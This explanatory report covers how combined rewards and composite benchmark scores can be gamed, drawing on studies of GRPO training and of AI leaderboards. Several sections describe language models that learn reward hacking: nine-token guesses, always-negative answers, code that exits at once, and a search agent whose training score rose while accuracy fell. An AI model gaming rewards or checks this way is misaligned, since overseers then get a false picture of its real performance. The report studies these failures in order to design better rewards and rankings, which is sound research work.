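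The proof compares the two actions under the same random outcomes. With probability η, both actions earn both rewards. Otherwise, the shortcut always earns one reward, while the real attempt earns one only with probability ρ. The shortcut's average reward is therefore never lower than the real attempt's and is sometimes higher. Even a model that almost always makes real attempts will occasionally try the shortcut and get an above-average reward, which makes the shortcut more common in the next groups.

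Li and colleagues computed the case above for a model that starts out making real attempts 45% of the time, taking the shortcut 5% of the time and doing nothing 50% of the time. Its true reward rises at first, as real attempts replace doing nothing, and falls only when the shortcut takes over, so a developer who stopped training early enough would see only improvement. The shortcut's probability reaches 99% after 10,235 updates.

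The theorem describes the average update instead of the random groups of real training, and it establishes where the process ends but not how long it takes. For one combination of values, the takeover needs a million updates. The theorem also assumes that the shortcut always earns its reward. If a short guess earned the brevity reward only 85% of the time, its expected combined reward would be 0.95, below that of the real attempt. The assumption is reasonable for brevity and format, since a model can learn to meet a word limit every time, but less reasonable for a judge's rating of tone.

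The shortcut is not always gaming, either. With true values of 0.9 and 0.1, it is the better action when the success rate is below one-ninth, because real attempts then succeed too rarely to be worth more. Li and colleagues call a behaviour multi-reward hacking only if it maximises the composite but is worth less to the owner than some alternative. This condition is narrower than Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable pair, which requires only that the two rewards rank some two policies in opposite orders.

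### Correctness, brevity and negative answers

In their main experiments, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B for 500 steps on hard mathematics problems, using two secondary rewards they designed themselves. One rewarded any response under 200 tokens, and some problems do have correct solutions that short. The other rewarded any final answer below zero, to imitate a faulty scorer. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer, so a correct answer can seldom earn this second reward.

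They tested the models on 1,498 other problems and reported pass@4, the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts. The gated reward in the last row includes secondary rewards only when the answer is correct.

| Reward used in training | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative answer | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.481 |
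| Equal weights | 0.220 | 0.041 | 0.138 | 0.026 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 0.616 | 0.202 | 0.040 |
| Gated reward | 0.581 | 0.632 | 0.453 | 0.494 |

With equal weights, the brevity reward led both models to write responses of about nine tokens, just enough for the answer template and a guessed number. The negative-answer reward made almost all their final answers negative. Reducing the secondary weight to 0.1 prevented this collapse only for the 4B model with the negative-answer reward. The 1.7B model eventually collapsed in the same way at every secondary weight from 0.1 to 0.5.

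The composite score would again have hidden the loss of accuracy. For single attempts with the brevity reward, the 4B model trained on equal weights gave responses that were correct 20.7% of the time and always short, for an average of 0.60. The gated model's responses were correct 43.8% of the time and short 70.5% of the time, for an average of 0.57. The model trained on correctness alone was correct most often, at 50.3%, but had the lowest average, 0.35.

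A comparison with the untrained model could mislead as well. The untrained 4B model had a pass@4 of only 0.076, so the guesser's 0.220 looks like progress. But Li and colleagues capped responses at 512 tokens, and the untrained model's responses averaged 497, so the cap probably cut many of them off before they reached an answer. Only a comparison with the run trained on correctness alone shows how much the brevity reward reduced performance. Another test used a small Llama model from Meta that was right about 6% of the time before training. There, a collapsed model still reached 86% of the accuracy achieved by training on correctness alone.

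Results for programming were similar. Li and colleagues rewarded programs for passing all tests and for running in under 60 milliseconds. When the two rewards were weighted equally, the 4B model's pass@4 fell to 0.350, compared with 0.593 when it was trained on correctness alone and 0.459 without training. When they instead rewarded running times under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program achieved, pass@4 fell to 0.108. Many of the resulting programs exited immediately without solving the problem.

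The largest model tested, with 30 billion parameters, stayed close to the correctness-only result for most of its training with the negative-answer reward. Its accuracy then collapsed to 0.044, compared with 0.708 for correctness alone. Good accuracy halfway through a run therefore does not prove that the weights are safe. Much larger models may behave differently, and so may secondary rewards that a developer chose for a product instead of an experiment.

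### Why a weight of 0.1 can count in full

With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, a long correct answer gets a reward nine times as large as a short wrong one. This may not help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, and two of them are short. The short answers get a reward of 0.1 and the other six get 0. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so each short answer gets an advantage of 1.73. With a brevity weight of 0.5, the rewards, mean and standard deviation are all five times larger, so the size of the weight cancels out and the advantage is still 1.73.

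The weight matters once the group also contains a correct answer. If one of the six long answers is right, its reward is 0.9 and its advantage is 2.62, while the advantage of the two short answers falls to −0.13. With equal weights, all three would have an advantage of 1.29. A small secondary weight therefore limits the influence of the secondary reward only on problems that the model sometimes solves.

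Li and colleagues calculated limits on the secondary reward's weight for groups of eight responses, where no response can earn both rewards. At a success rate of 0.5, a model that starts out mostly making real attempts settles on them under GRPO if the secondary weight is at most 0.52 times the main weight. If the model starts out favouring the shortcut, the limit is 0.29. At a success rate of 0.3, the limit is 0.21 for a model that starts with mostly real attempts. For one that starts out favouring the shortcut, no secondary weight is low enough, not even a thousandth of the main one. Training data mix easy and hard problems, so a weight that is safe for one problem can fail on another.

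This doesn't fully explain why the 4B model withstood the negative-answer reward and the 1.7B model did not. Before training, the 4B model was right in about 5% of single attempts, slightly less than the 1.7B model's 7%. It may have learned faster and so stopped producing all-wrong groups sooner, but a developer could not have predicted that from the starting scores.

A variant called Dr.GRPO subtracts the group mean but skips the division. In the two-reward model, it settles on real attempts whenever the ratio of secondary to main weight is below the success rate. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the success rate must be above about 0.11. Li and colleagues trained language models with Dr.GRPO only on equal weights, so their experiments don't show whether a small secondary weight without the division would have prevented the 1.7B model's failure.

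The cancellation also affects Yuan and colleagues' adaptive weights, because these never reach zero. In a group with no correct answers, a neatly formatted answer gets the same advantage whether the format weight is 1 or 0.065. Their method can therefore help only through groups that contain at least one correct answer.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Li and colleagues' remedy is to change the aggregation rule. With one secondary reward, the gated reward is

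main × (1 + λ × secondary) / (1 + λ)

They set λ to 1, so a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct one earns 1. If every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards are identical and provide no training signal. Li and colleagues prove that in the two-reward model, GRPO then converges to the real attempt for any positive λ, as long as real attempts sometimes succeed and the two rewards don't always occur together.

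On the 4B model, the gated reward shortened responses from an average of 310 tokens to 175. The share of responses that were both correct and short rose from 11.8% with correctness alone to 33.2%, but pass@4 fell from 0.634 to 0.581. The results depended little on λ. On the 1.7B model, single-attempt accuracy stayed between 0.254 and 0.282 as λ went from 0.25 to 4, compared with 0.310 for correctness alone.

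The gate needs a main reward, and Li and colleagues propose a way to identify it without anyone specifying it. They train a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then measure how far each copy has moved from the original. For every token the copy writes, they divide its probability under the copy by its probability under the original and take the logarithm, then average these values. The reward with the smallest average becomes the main one. They reason that the original model almost never used shortcuts such as always giving the same negative number, so a copy that has learned one writes text that is very improbable under the original.

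On the 4B model, the brevity copy moved by 4.18 per token and the correctness copy by 1.01. Correctness had the smaller value in all eight comparisons. If measured on text written by the original model, brevity would have had the smaller value here, 0.15 against 0.68, because such text contains hardly any of the new nine-token guesses.

But a small movement shows only that the rewarded behaviour was already common. If the company's assistant already used the right layout in most answers, training on format alone would barely change it, and the procedure might select format as the main reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low movement doesn't guarantee agreement with the true objective. An owner who knows that correctness comes first can skip the procedure and apply the gate directly.

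Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, arrived at a similar gate after a training run failed. The agent answered questions using a search tool. Its reward added the word overlap between its answer and the reference answer to a bonus for using the retrieved text, then subtracted penalties for many searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. At step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but the exact-match rate had fallen to about 19.9%.

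The run broke down at step 1,302 with overlong outputs. Verma suspected the length limit and doubled it, but the breakdown recurred at step 1,416. Verma concluded that the structure of the reward was at fault, although other causes remain possible.

Verma's replacement multiplies the bonus and the penalties by F/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), which grows with the word overlap F. This factor is 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.31 at an overlap of 0.5 and 0.73 at full overlap. A half-right answer therefore gets some credit for good search behaviour, whereas it would get none under Li and colleagues' gate because their main reward is either 0 or 1. Verma reports that the gaming stopped. This is one practitioner's account of one agent, but it shows the same failure with secondary rewards that had a practical purpose.

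Because Verma's formula puts the penalties inside the gate, an agent that gives a completely wrong answer is not penalized for twenty useless searches. A company that also wants to discourage waste on failed attempts would have to leave the penalty for useless searches outside the gate, so that it lowers the agent's score even when a wrong answer earns no reward.

Gating also makes the whole reward depend on one scorer. If that scorer marks a confident wrong answer as correct, the answer receives the main reward and becomes eligible for the others. The method assumes a single main goal. Li and colleagues leave cases with several main goals for later work, such as a medical assistant that must be both accurate and safe.

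### Constraints, separate normalisation and the minimum rule

Li and colleagues also tested other ways of combining two rewards on the same problems. The figures are again pass@4.

| Rule | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative answer | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller of the two rewards | 0.219 | 0.051 | 0.142 | 0.387 |
| Constraint on the secondary reward | 0.222 | 0.040 | 0.140 | 0.035 |
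| Separate normalisation | 0.217 | 0.021 | 0.151 | 0.033 |
| Distance from the Pareto front | 0.203 | 0.040 | 0.151 | 0.032 |

The minimum rule rewards only responses that earn both rewards. The theorem doesn't apply to this rule because it gives no credit to a short wrong answer, but it also gives none to a long correct solution. Lucky short guesses probably made up a large share of the few responses that earned anything early on, and GRPO reinforced them. With the negative-answer reward, the rule can give credit only on the 5% of problems whose true answer is negative. The 1.7B model stalled at 0.387 with rewards this sparse, and the 4B model collapsed.

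The constraint required at least half of all responses to earn the secondary reward. An automatic multiplier raised the secondary weight while the share was below half and lowered it afterwards. Once the models passed the target, the multiplier fell to zero within about twenty steps and training continued on correctness alone. The 4B model was still writing nine-token guesses at the end. By then its groups probably contained too few real solutions to learn from. The experiment set a minimum share of short responses, so it did not test Lonkar's proposal to set separate limits on errors in the critical component.

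Separate normalisation standardises each reward within the group before adding them, so that a reward with a wide spread cannot dominate the total. It also gives a large advantage to responses that earn a rare reward, including those that earn it by a shortcut. Li and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this method, but their calculations show that the outcome depends on compatibility. With a success rate of 0.9 and the same starting point as before, the method led the model to the shortcut when compatibility was 0.1 but kept it making real attempts when compatibility was 0.2.

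This may explain why Yuan and colleagues got a milder result from GDPO, a related method that also normalises each reward separately. Qwen3-4B had an accuracy of 52.54 after training with GDPO and fixed equal weights, compared with 37.53 under GRPO. Their length reward allowed solutions of up to 2,800 tokens, so a correct answer could easily earn all three rewards, whereas Li and colleagues' limit of 200 tokens excluded most correct solutions.

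The last rule comes from an image-generation method in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The method collects the best outputs for each prompt into a Pareto front, the set of outputs that no other output beats on one reward without losing on another, and trains the model to move its remaining outputs towards that front. In Li and colleagues' adaptation to language models, each answer's reward depends on its distance from the front of its own group. If no answer in the group is both right and short, the right long answers and the wrong short ones are all on the front and get the same reward. Ba and colleagues report good results for images, including a win rate of nearly 80% with human raters, so the adaptation's failure is not evidence against using the original method there.

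Ba and colleagues also propose a more revealing measure than an average. They calculate the share of outputs that beat a baseline on every reward and the share that do worse on every reward. An output that scores higher on layout but lower on correctness counts towards neither share.

A common safeguard against gaming is to penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Li and colleagues added such a penalty to training with equally weighted rewards. At a strength of 0.01 the models collapsed anyway, and at a strength of 1 they learned almost nothing.

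### When summed rewards do less harm

Summing rewards with fixed weights does not always cause a large drop in accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the same three rewards with PPO, accuracy was 54.34, close to the untrained model's 55.92. DeepSeek-Math-7B, a weaker model, improved from 8.49 to 15.87 under GRPO with fixed equal weights, and to 18.60 with adaptive weights. A model that solves few problems has little accuracy to lose, and the accuracy reward still helps it improve.

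Yuan and colleagues also trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages, with one reward for correctness and one for citations. On ELI5, a set of questions that need long explanations, training with fixed reward weights lowered Llama-3.1-8B's correctness score from 21.67 to 14.83 and raised its citation score from 38.87 to 71.71. For one question in these experiments, the passages contained the answer, "Rob Davies", but the model wrote a fluent, properly cited description of a government department and never named him. On ASQA, another question set, fixed weights raised both scores.

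Fixed weights did best where the rewards tended to rise together. In a third experiment, Yuan and colleagues rewarded helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and training with equal weights raised all three. Adaptive weights added only about half a point to the average. However, the same reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the scores in both training and the final test, so the test could not have detected a model that had learned to exploit ArmoRM's errors.

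Gating also had a smaller advantage in some of Li and colleagues' tests. They trained two Llama models with a brevity reward for responses under 128 tokens. On the 8B model, equal weights and the minimum rule kept accuracy between 0.55 and 0.62 because the model learned to reason within the limit. The constraint kept accuracy above 0.6, and the gate reached 0.627. Training on correctness alone reached 0.766, with responses averaging 379 tokens instead of the gated model's 139. Every method that shortened responses lowered accuracy, which suggests that brevity and correctness conflicted here regardless of the aggregation rule.

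## How scales, overlapping tests and formulas change the real weights

A weight determines how much a gain on one component adds to the composite, but the component's effect on the ranking also depends on the scale of its scores, how much the systems differ on it, and whether it rises and falls with the other components. When Yuan and colleagues trained a model on three equally weighted rewards, the format and length rewards drove the outcome because they were easy to earn. The influence of components can be just as uneven in a ranking of finished systems, even if no one has optimised for the score.

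### The variance of a weighted sum

A component on which all systems score the same adds the same amount to every composite, so the ranking would be identical without it. Only differences between systems can move the ranking. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of two components across the systems, and let ρ be the correlation between them. With weights w₁ and w₂, the variance of the composite is

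variance = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂ρσ₁σ₂

One way to measure a component's real influence is to credit it with its own term and half of the shared term:

share of component 1 = (w₁²σ₁² + w₁w₂ρσ₁σ₂) / variance

Suppose the company tests a dozen more assistants and scores them only on correctness, with a weight of 0.5, and format, with a weight of 0.3. Their correctness scores are similar, with a standard deviation of 0.05, but their format scores vary more, with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the two components are uncorrelated, correctness adds 0.000625 to the variance of the composite score and format adds 0.0036. Correctness has the larger weight but accounts for only about 15% of the variance.

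If more accurate assistants tend to have worse layouts, with a correlation of −0.4, the share of correctness drops below 1%. At −0.5 the share becomes negative, so assistants with higher composite scores are slightly less accurate on average.

Metrics with equal weights can still affect a composite score unequally. *The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) uses three equally weighted metrics to rate how economically organisations use AI models. It estimates how much of the composite's variation depends on each metric, alone or together with the others, and the values range from 0.25 to 0.46. These estimates are rough because the method assumes the metrics are independent, and they are not.

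An owner can equalise the spreads by dividing each component by its standard deviation. If the components are uncorrelated, their shares of the composite's variance are then proportional to the squares of their weights, so weights of 0.5 and 0.3 give shares of 74% and 26%. But this also magnifies noise. On 100 questions, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of 0.04 among assistants that are all 80% accurate, so much of the observed 0.05 may be due to chance. The standard deviations also change whenever a new system joins the comparison.

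Developers can gain from gaming a component even if it accounts for little of the variance in the composite. If every assistant scores 0.60 on format, format has no effect on the ranking, but the first developer to raise that score to 0.95 still gains 0.105 on the composite.

### A ten percent weight worth 0.05 points

Differences in scale can all but remove a component from a composite. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, describe a competition in which AI agents answered questions about industrial equipment such as chillers. One track tested planning and the other tested execution. In each track, a team's score was

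track score = 0.6 × public score + 0.3 × hidden score + 0.1 × semantic match

The final score weighted planning at 0.4 and execution at 0.6. The public and hidden scores ran from 0 to 100, but the organisers left the semantic match on a scale from 0 to 1. With a weight of 0.1, the semantic match could add at most 0.1 points to a track score, while the public score could add 60. Patel and colleagues report that the semantic match added no more than 0.05 points.

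The team Smart Maintenance Crew won with 57.002 points, ahead of WaterLevel with 56.775. Patel and colleagues then recalculated the result under other scoring choices.

| Scoring choice | Winner | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Official formula | Smart Maintenance Crew | 0.227 |
| Semantic match removed | Smart Maintenance Crew | 0.230 |
| Semantic match multiplied by 100 | WaterLevel | 0.126 |
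| Equal weights for the two tracks | WaterLevel | 0.398 |

Removing the semantic match changed the lead by 0.003 points. WaterLevel did better on the semantic match, and on the proper scale that advantage would have been worth about 0.36 points, enough for it to win. Third and fourth place, which were 0.001 points apart, would also have switched.

The track weights also affected who won. Smart Maintenance Crew led by 2.7 points on execution and trailed by 3.5 on planning, so it wins only if execution has a weight above roughly 0.56. The organisers chose 0.6 because they considered execution harder and closer to real use. This is a reasonable argument for giving execution more weight, but it supports 0.55 equally well, and Smart Maintenance Crew would have lost at that weight.

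Patel and colleagues also tried 80 combinations of track weights and scales for the semantic match, and the official winner stayed first in 44% of them. They call most of these combinations plausible, which is generous because the track weights ranged from ignoring execution to ignoring planning, so the 44% is not the probability that the right team won. The winning margin is more informative. Each hidden test had 11 questions, so one more correct answer in planning would have added 1.09 points to the final score, nearly five times that margin.

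The public score had the largest weight, but it could not separate the top four teams on planning, who all scored 72.73. Teams could also submit up to 50 times, and the organisers used each team's best public result. A lucky run could therefore raise a team's public score, which had twice the weight of the hidden score. Among the 13 teams with execution results, the correlation between public and hidden scores was −0.13, although the sample is too small to establish much.

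### Tests that overlap

Two tests that rank systems in nearly the same way act like one test with a larger weight. If two components have equal weights and equal standard deviations, the standard deviation of their sum is 1.41 times that of either one when they are uncorrelated, and 1.98 times when their correlation is 0.96.

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found this correlation between BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 academic subjects. Both tests were part of the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of open models, which weighted its six tests equally.

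To measure the overlap, Sha and Zhao decomposed the differences between 4,576 models into independent patterns. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the shares of variation that these patterns account for, the effective dimensionality is

effective dimensionality = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The effective number of patterns in a set of scores would be 6 if six patterns were equally important and 1 if there were only one. For the leaderboard it was 1.7, and one pattern accounted for about three-quarters of the variation. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective number by less than 0.02. Removing IFEval, a test of following instructions, changed it by 0.30, more than removing any other test.

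The ranking without MMLU-Pro was similar overall, and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. But the leader fell to fourth, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. The two overlapping tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, together make up one-third of the original score. Without MMLU-Pro, BBH alone makes up one-fifth, and this change in weight is enough to reorder models with similar totals.

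The leader's position also depended on the weights. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights, and another model came first in 38% of them. In all, 23 models led at least once. On MATH, a test of competition mathematics, the leader under equal weights was in the top tenth but ranked only 441st.

Sha and Zhao also prove a limit on how well a composite can represent two tests at once. Put both tests on a scale with a standard deviation of 1 and give each a weight of one-half. The composite then has a variance of (1 + ρ)/2, and its covariance with either test is also (1 + ρ)/2. Its correlation with each test is therefore

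√((1 + ρ)/2)

No other positive weights can raise the lower of the two correlations above this value. For BBH and MMLU-Pro, the limit is 0.99, so their average represents both well. For MATH and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, the correlation among 188 selected models was −0.64, which gives a limit of 0.42. The 0.42 is approximate because the theorem concerns ordinary correlations, while Sha and Zhao apply it to rank correlations.

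Among all 4,576 models, MATH and MuSR had a correlation of about 0.5, because the leaderboard mixes small and large models and the large ones tend to do better on both tests. The effective dimensionality of the six tests was 2.65 among the weakest models, 1.40 in the upper middle and 2.52 among the strongest. The owner of a composite score should therefore check how much its tests overlap on the systems that readers choose between.

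Overlapping tests can help expose gaming. If a developer trains a model on leaked BBH questions, its BBH score will rise but its MMLU-Pro score won't, and the gap will stand out because the two scores normally move together. The owner of a composite score can keep this safeguard by running both tests and giving them the combined weight of one.

### When the weights hardly matter

Some rankings hold even when their weights change a lot. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) had seven models each run a simulated online clothing shop, mostly for 30 days at a time. Its composite score weighted business results at 0.7, reliability (shipping on time and handling returns) at 0.2, and continuity (the share of working periods in which the agent was active) at 0.1.

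The table shows the business and reliability scores and three versions of the composite. The second version lowers the weight of business to 0.5 and raises the weight of reliability to 0.4. The third uses only the business score.

| Model | Business | Reliability | Original composite | With more weight on reliability | With business alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.614 |
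| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.834 | 0.668 | 0.720 | 0.573 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.822 | 0.629 | 0.689 | 0.520 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.805 | 0.587 | 0.655 | 0.465 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.719 | 0.552 | 0.608 | 0.440 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.799 | 0.538 | 0.619 | 0.398 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 | 0.644 | 0.387 | 0.471 | 0.226 |

The top four keep their order because they have the same order on business and on reliability. If one system is better on every component where two systems differ, no positive weights can reverse their order. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol switch places because Gemini leads by 0.042 on business and trails by 0.080 on reliability. Smart Maintenance Crew and WaterLevel each led in one track, and the company's systems A and B are similarly split. Before arguing about weights, an owner can check which pairs of systems are split this way, since only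 those pairs can change places.

Continuity was 1.000 for all seven models, so its weight of 0.1 added the same amount to every composite. With the variance formula extended to three components, business accounts for about 87% of the variance between the models, reliability for 13% and continuity for none.

Continuity is still useful because a component that every current system passes can stop future systems from gaining by failing it. Raghuvanshi and colleagues also trained a weaker model, Qwen3.5-27B, which scored only 0.521 on continuity before training. An early version of the measure ignored the periods after an agent quit, so an agent that quit after 5 of 60 periods still scored 1.0. They closed this loophole by dividing the number of periods played by the total number in the task.

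As systems improve and every leading model scores close to the maximum on a test, that test's real influence shrinks towards zero, even though its assigned weight hasn't changed.

### Geometric, harmonic and minimum rules

A weighted sum lets good layout make up for wrong answers, so an owner may try a formula that limits this. The weighted geometric mean raises each component score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. The weighted harmonic mean divides each weight by its component's score, adds the quotients and takes the reciprocal of the total. The minimum rule uses only the lowest component score.

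For system A, with scores of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50 and the company's first weights, the two means are

geometric mean = 0.80^0.5 × 0.60^0.3 × 0.50^0.2 = 0.67

harmonic mean = 1 / (0.5/0.80 + 0.3/0.60 + 0.2/0.50) = 0.66

The table compares A and B with an invented system C, which answers 5% of questions correctly but gets full marks for format and brevity.

| Formula | System A | System B | System C |
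|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Weighted harmonic mean | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Weighted sum, correctness at least 0.7 | 0.68 | excluded | excluded |

The two means and the minimum rule push the useless system C far down, but B still beats A under all three. These formulas penalise a low score on any component, and A scores low on format and brevity. Under the minimum rule, A loses because its lowest score, 0.50 for brevity, is below B's lowest, 0.55 for correctness.

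The geometric and harmonic means can strengthen the incentive to work on format. Suppose again that an hour's work on A adds either 0.01 to correctness or 0.04 to format. An hour on format then raises the composite 2.4 times as much as an hour on correctness under the weighted sum, 3.2 times as much under the geometric mean, and 4.3 times as much under the harmonic mean. The ratio is higher under the two means because format is A's weaker component. For a system like B, whose weaker component is correctness, both means shift the incentive towards correctness.

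Under the minimum rule, only improving the weakest component raises the score. A's correctness could fall from 0.80 to 0.50 without changing A's score. A scores higher than B under all three formulas if A's answers are cut to 40 words.

One advantage of the geometric mean over a sum is that the ranking stays the same if the owner records a component on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, because every system's composite shrinks by the same factor. With a geometric mean, the scaling mistake in the CODS competition would not have changed the ranking.

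However, the geometric mean is sensitive to where the scale begins. Wong and colleagues tested it on scores normalised so that the worst organisation on each metric gets 0. A single zero makes the product zero, so they replaced zeros with 0.000000001. With three equally weighted metrics, the worst organisation on any one of them still scores at most 0.001, however well it does on the other two.

### Ten tasks out of 498

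The harmonic mean can give a few failures most of the influence. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, audited benchmarks in which an AI agent edits a program to make it run faster. One of them, SWE-fficiency, has 498 tasks. For each task, it divides the speedup the agent achieved by the speedup of an expert's reference solution. It then combines the resulting ratios rᵢ into a harmonic mean, treating any ratio below 0.001 as 0.001:

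score = 498 / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r₄₉₈)

A task on which the agent matches the expert adds 1 to the denominator. A task on which the agent's code runs twice as fast as the expert's adds 0.5, but one with a ratio of 0.001 adds 1,000. An agent that matches the expert on 497 tasks and has a ratio of 0.001 on the remaining one therefore scores 498/1,497, or 0.33.

Chen and colleagues examined the submissions of eight agents, each built on a different model. The worst ten tasks made up 58.5% to 82.8% of the denominator, depending on the agent. For the agent using Claude Opus 4.5, a single task made up 33.6%.

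SWE-fficiency scores a failed edit as if the program were unchanged, so the penalty for failure depends on how much the expert sped up the program. A failed attempt adds 500 to the denominator if the reference solution is 500 times faster than the original, but only 2 if it is twice as fast. A developer who wants a higher score should therefore concentrate on the few programs with very large reference speedups and can largely neglect the rest.

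To see how much this affected the ranking, Chen and colleagues raised the lowest possible ratio from 0.001 to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2. Six of the eight agents changed rank. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from first to third, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from third to first, and GPT-5 fell from second to fifth. Chen and colleagues don't claim that 0.5 is the correct limit, and a buyer who fears rare disasters may prefer a score that a few failures dominate. But that buyer can't tell from the published score whether an agent did poorly on most tasks or very badly on ten.

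Another benchmark in the audit, GSO, counts a task as solved only if the edited program is correct and at least as fast as the expert's. GSO and SWE-fficiency disagreed about which agent was better in nine of 28 pairs. When Chen and colleagues scored the SWE-fficiency results by GSO's rule, the two benchmarks disagreed on six pairs. The formula therefore explains part of the disagreement, and the rest comes from differences in the tasks and in how the agents handled them.

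### Multiplied penalties

When penalties are multiplied, stopping early can raise the score. Suppose a driving simulator scores a car by the share of the route it completes, multiplied by 0.7 for each traffic violation. A car that completes the route with six violations scores 1 × 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12. If it stops halfway, after three violations, it scores 0.5 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.17. Driving the second half doubles the completion factor but cuts the penalty factor by about two-thirds.

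Multiplying route completion by the violation penalty is meant to prevent a reckless car from making up for violations by covering more distance, but on a long route it gives a careful developer a reason to have the car park before the end. The owner can remove this incentive by calculating the penalty from violations per kilometre and applying it to the whole route. The car that parks halfway would then score 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06, half of what it would score by finishing.

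### Thresholds

The threshold on correctness is the only rule in the comparison that excludes B, and the only one that singles out correctness. Lonkar's limits on critical errors also single it out, and the gated rewards that Li and colleagues used in training apply the same idea to each answer.

A threshold stops high scores on other components from making up for a low score on the critical one, but the threshold itself gives no extra credit above the limit. Once a system reaches 0.70, its developer has the same incentives as under the weighted sum. System A's developer could let correctness drop from 0.80 to 0.70 in exchange for better layout. GSO applies its threshold to each task, so an agent that achieves 95% of the expert's speedup on a task gets no credit for it, and a developer gains most by improving results on tasks that fall just short.

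Chance also affects whether a system near the limit passes. On 100 random questions, a system with a long-run accuracy of 72% will score below 0.70 in almost three tests out of ten. A system at 66% will pass nearly one test in four, so a developer allowed to retest it with new questions will probably get a pass within a few attempts. B, at 55%, would almost never pass. The owner can reduce these errors by using more questions and limiting the number of attempts.

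A pass mark can also reverse a ranking based on averages. In StoreBench, people with online retail experience had a higher mean composite than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 0.708 against 0.700, but passed 39% of cases, compared with 49% for the model. The human scores varied more, and a very good result counts as one pass, just like a narrow one. The comparison is imperfect because the human figures use one selected result per case, while the model's average three attempts. Raghuvanshi and colleagues set the pass marks for their original weights, so they didn't recalculate pass rates under the other weights. An owner who changes the weights also has to set new pass marks.

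### Letting each system choose its weights

Benefit-of-the-doubt weighting avoids choosing common weights. It gives each system the weights that make it look best, provided that no system scores above 1 under those weights. If xᵢⱼ is system j's score on component i, system k's score is

score of k = the largest possible value of w₁x₁ₖ + w₂x₂ₖ + … + wₙxₙₖ

subject to w₁x₁ⱼ + w₂x₂ⱼ + … + wₙxₙⱼ ≤ 1 for every system j, with no negative weights

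The method suits comparisons in which the participants have different legitimate priorities. A low score is informative because the system does worse than some competitor under every possible set of weights. A high score is much less informative, since system A can score 1 by putting all its weight on correctness, but B can also reach 1, and so can the useless system C, by counting only format.

Wong and colleagues saw the same problem in data on 39 organisations. Seven got a perfect score, several of them by putting nearly all their weight on one metric. The ranking had a correlation of only 0.14 with the one from equal weights. One organisation rose from 34th to 2nd because it was strong on a single metric, and another fell from 8th to 32nd.

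To make the scores less dependent on a few exceptional organisations, Wong and colleagues compared each organisation with 15 randomly chosen ones, repeated this 500 times and averaged the results. The correlation with equal weights rose to 0.54, but 36 of the 39 organisations then scored above 90 out of 100. Wong and colleagues work for Yasu, a company that offers the index, and they acknowledge that there is no independent measure to check it against.

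An owner can limit the exploit by restricting the weights. If at least half of a system's score had to come from correctness, C could score no more than about 0.12. But to set this restriction, the owner has to judge how much correctness matters, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Publishing how fragile a ranking is

Every formula requires judgement, so the score's owner should publish how much the ranking depends on that judgement. The owner can measure this with a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the ranking under other defensible weights, scales and formulas. This takes little extra work when the component scores already exist, because the systems don't have to answer the tests again. Outsiders often can't do it because they see only the composite.

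Patel and colleagues recommend reporting such a check alongside the official ranking, but in their own competition it came only after the awards. A review of the scorer before publication would have revealed the difference in scales. Some owners of composites already include such an analysis in their documentation. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) ranks countries on 38 indicators, and its methodology has an appendix on uncertainty, modelling choices and sensitivity to individual indicators.

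The owner should choose the range of alternative weights before seeing the results, because the range largely determines how stable the ranking looks. The Open LLM Leaderboard's leader changed in 12% of trials when Sha and Zhao drew weights close to equal, and in 63% when they drew very uneven weights. An owner could truthfully publish either figure, so readers also need to know which weights the owner tried.

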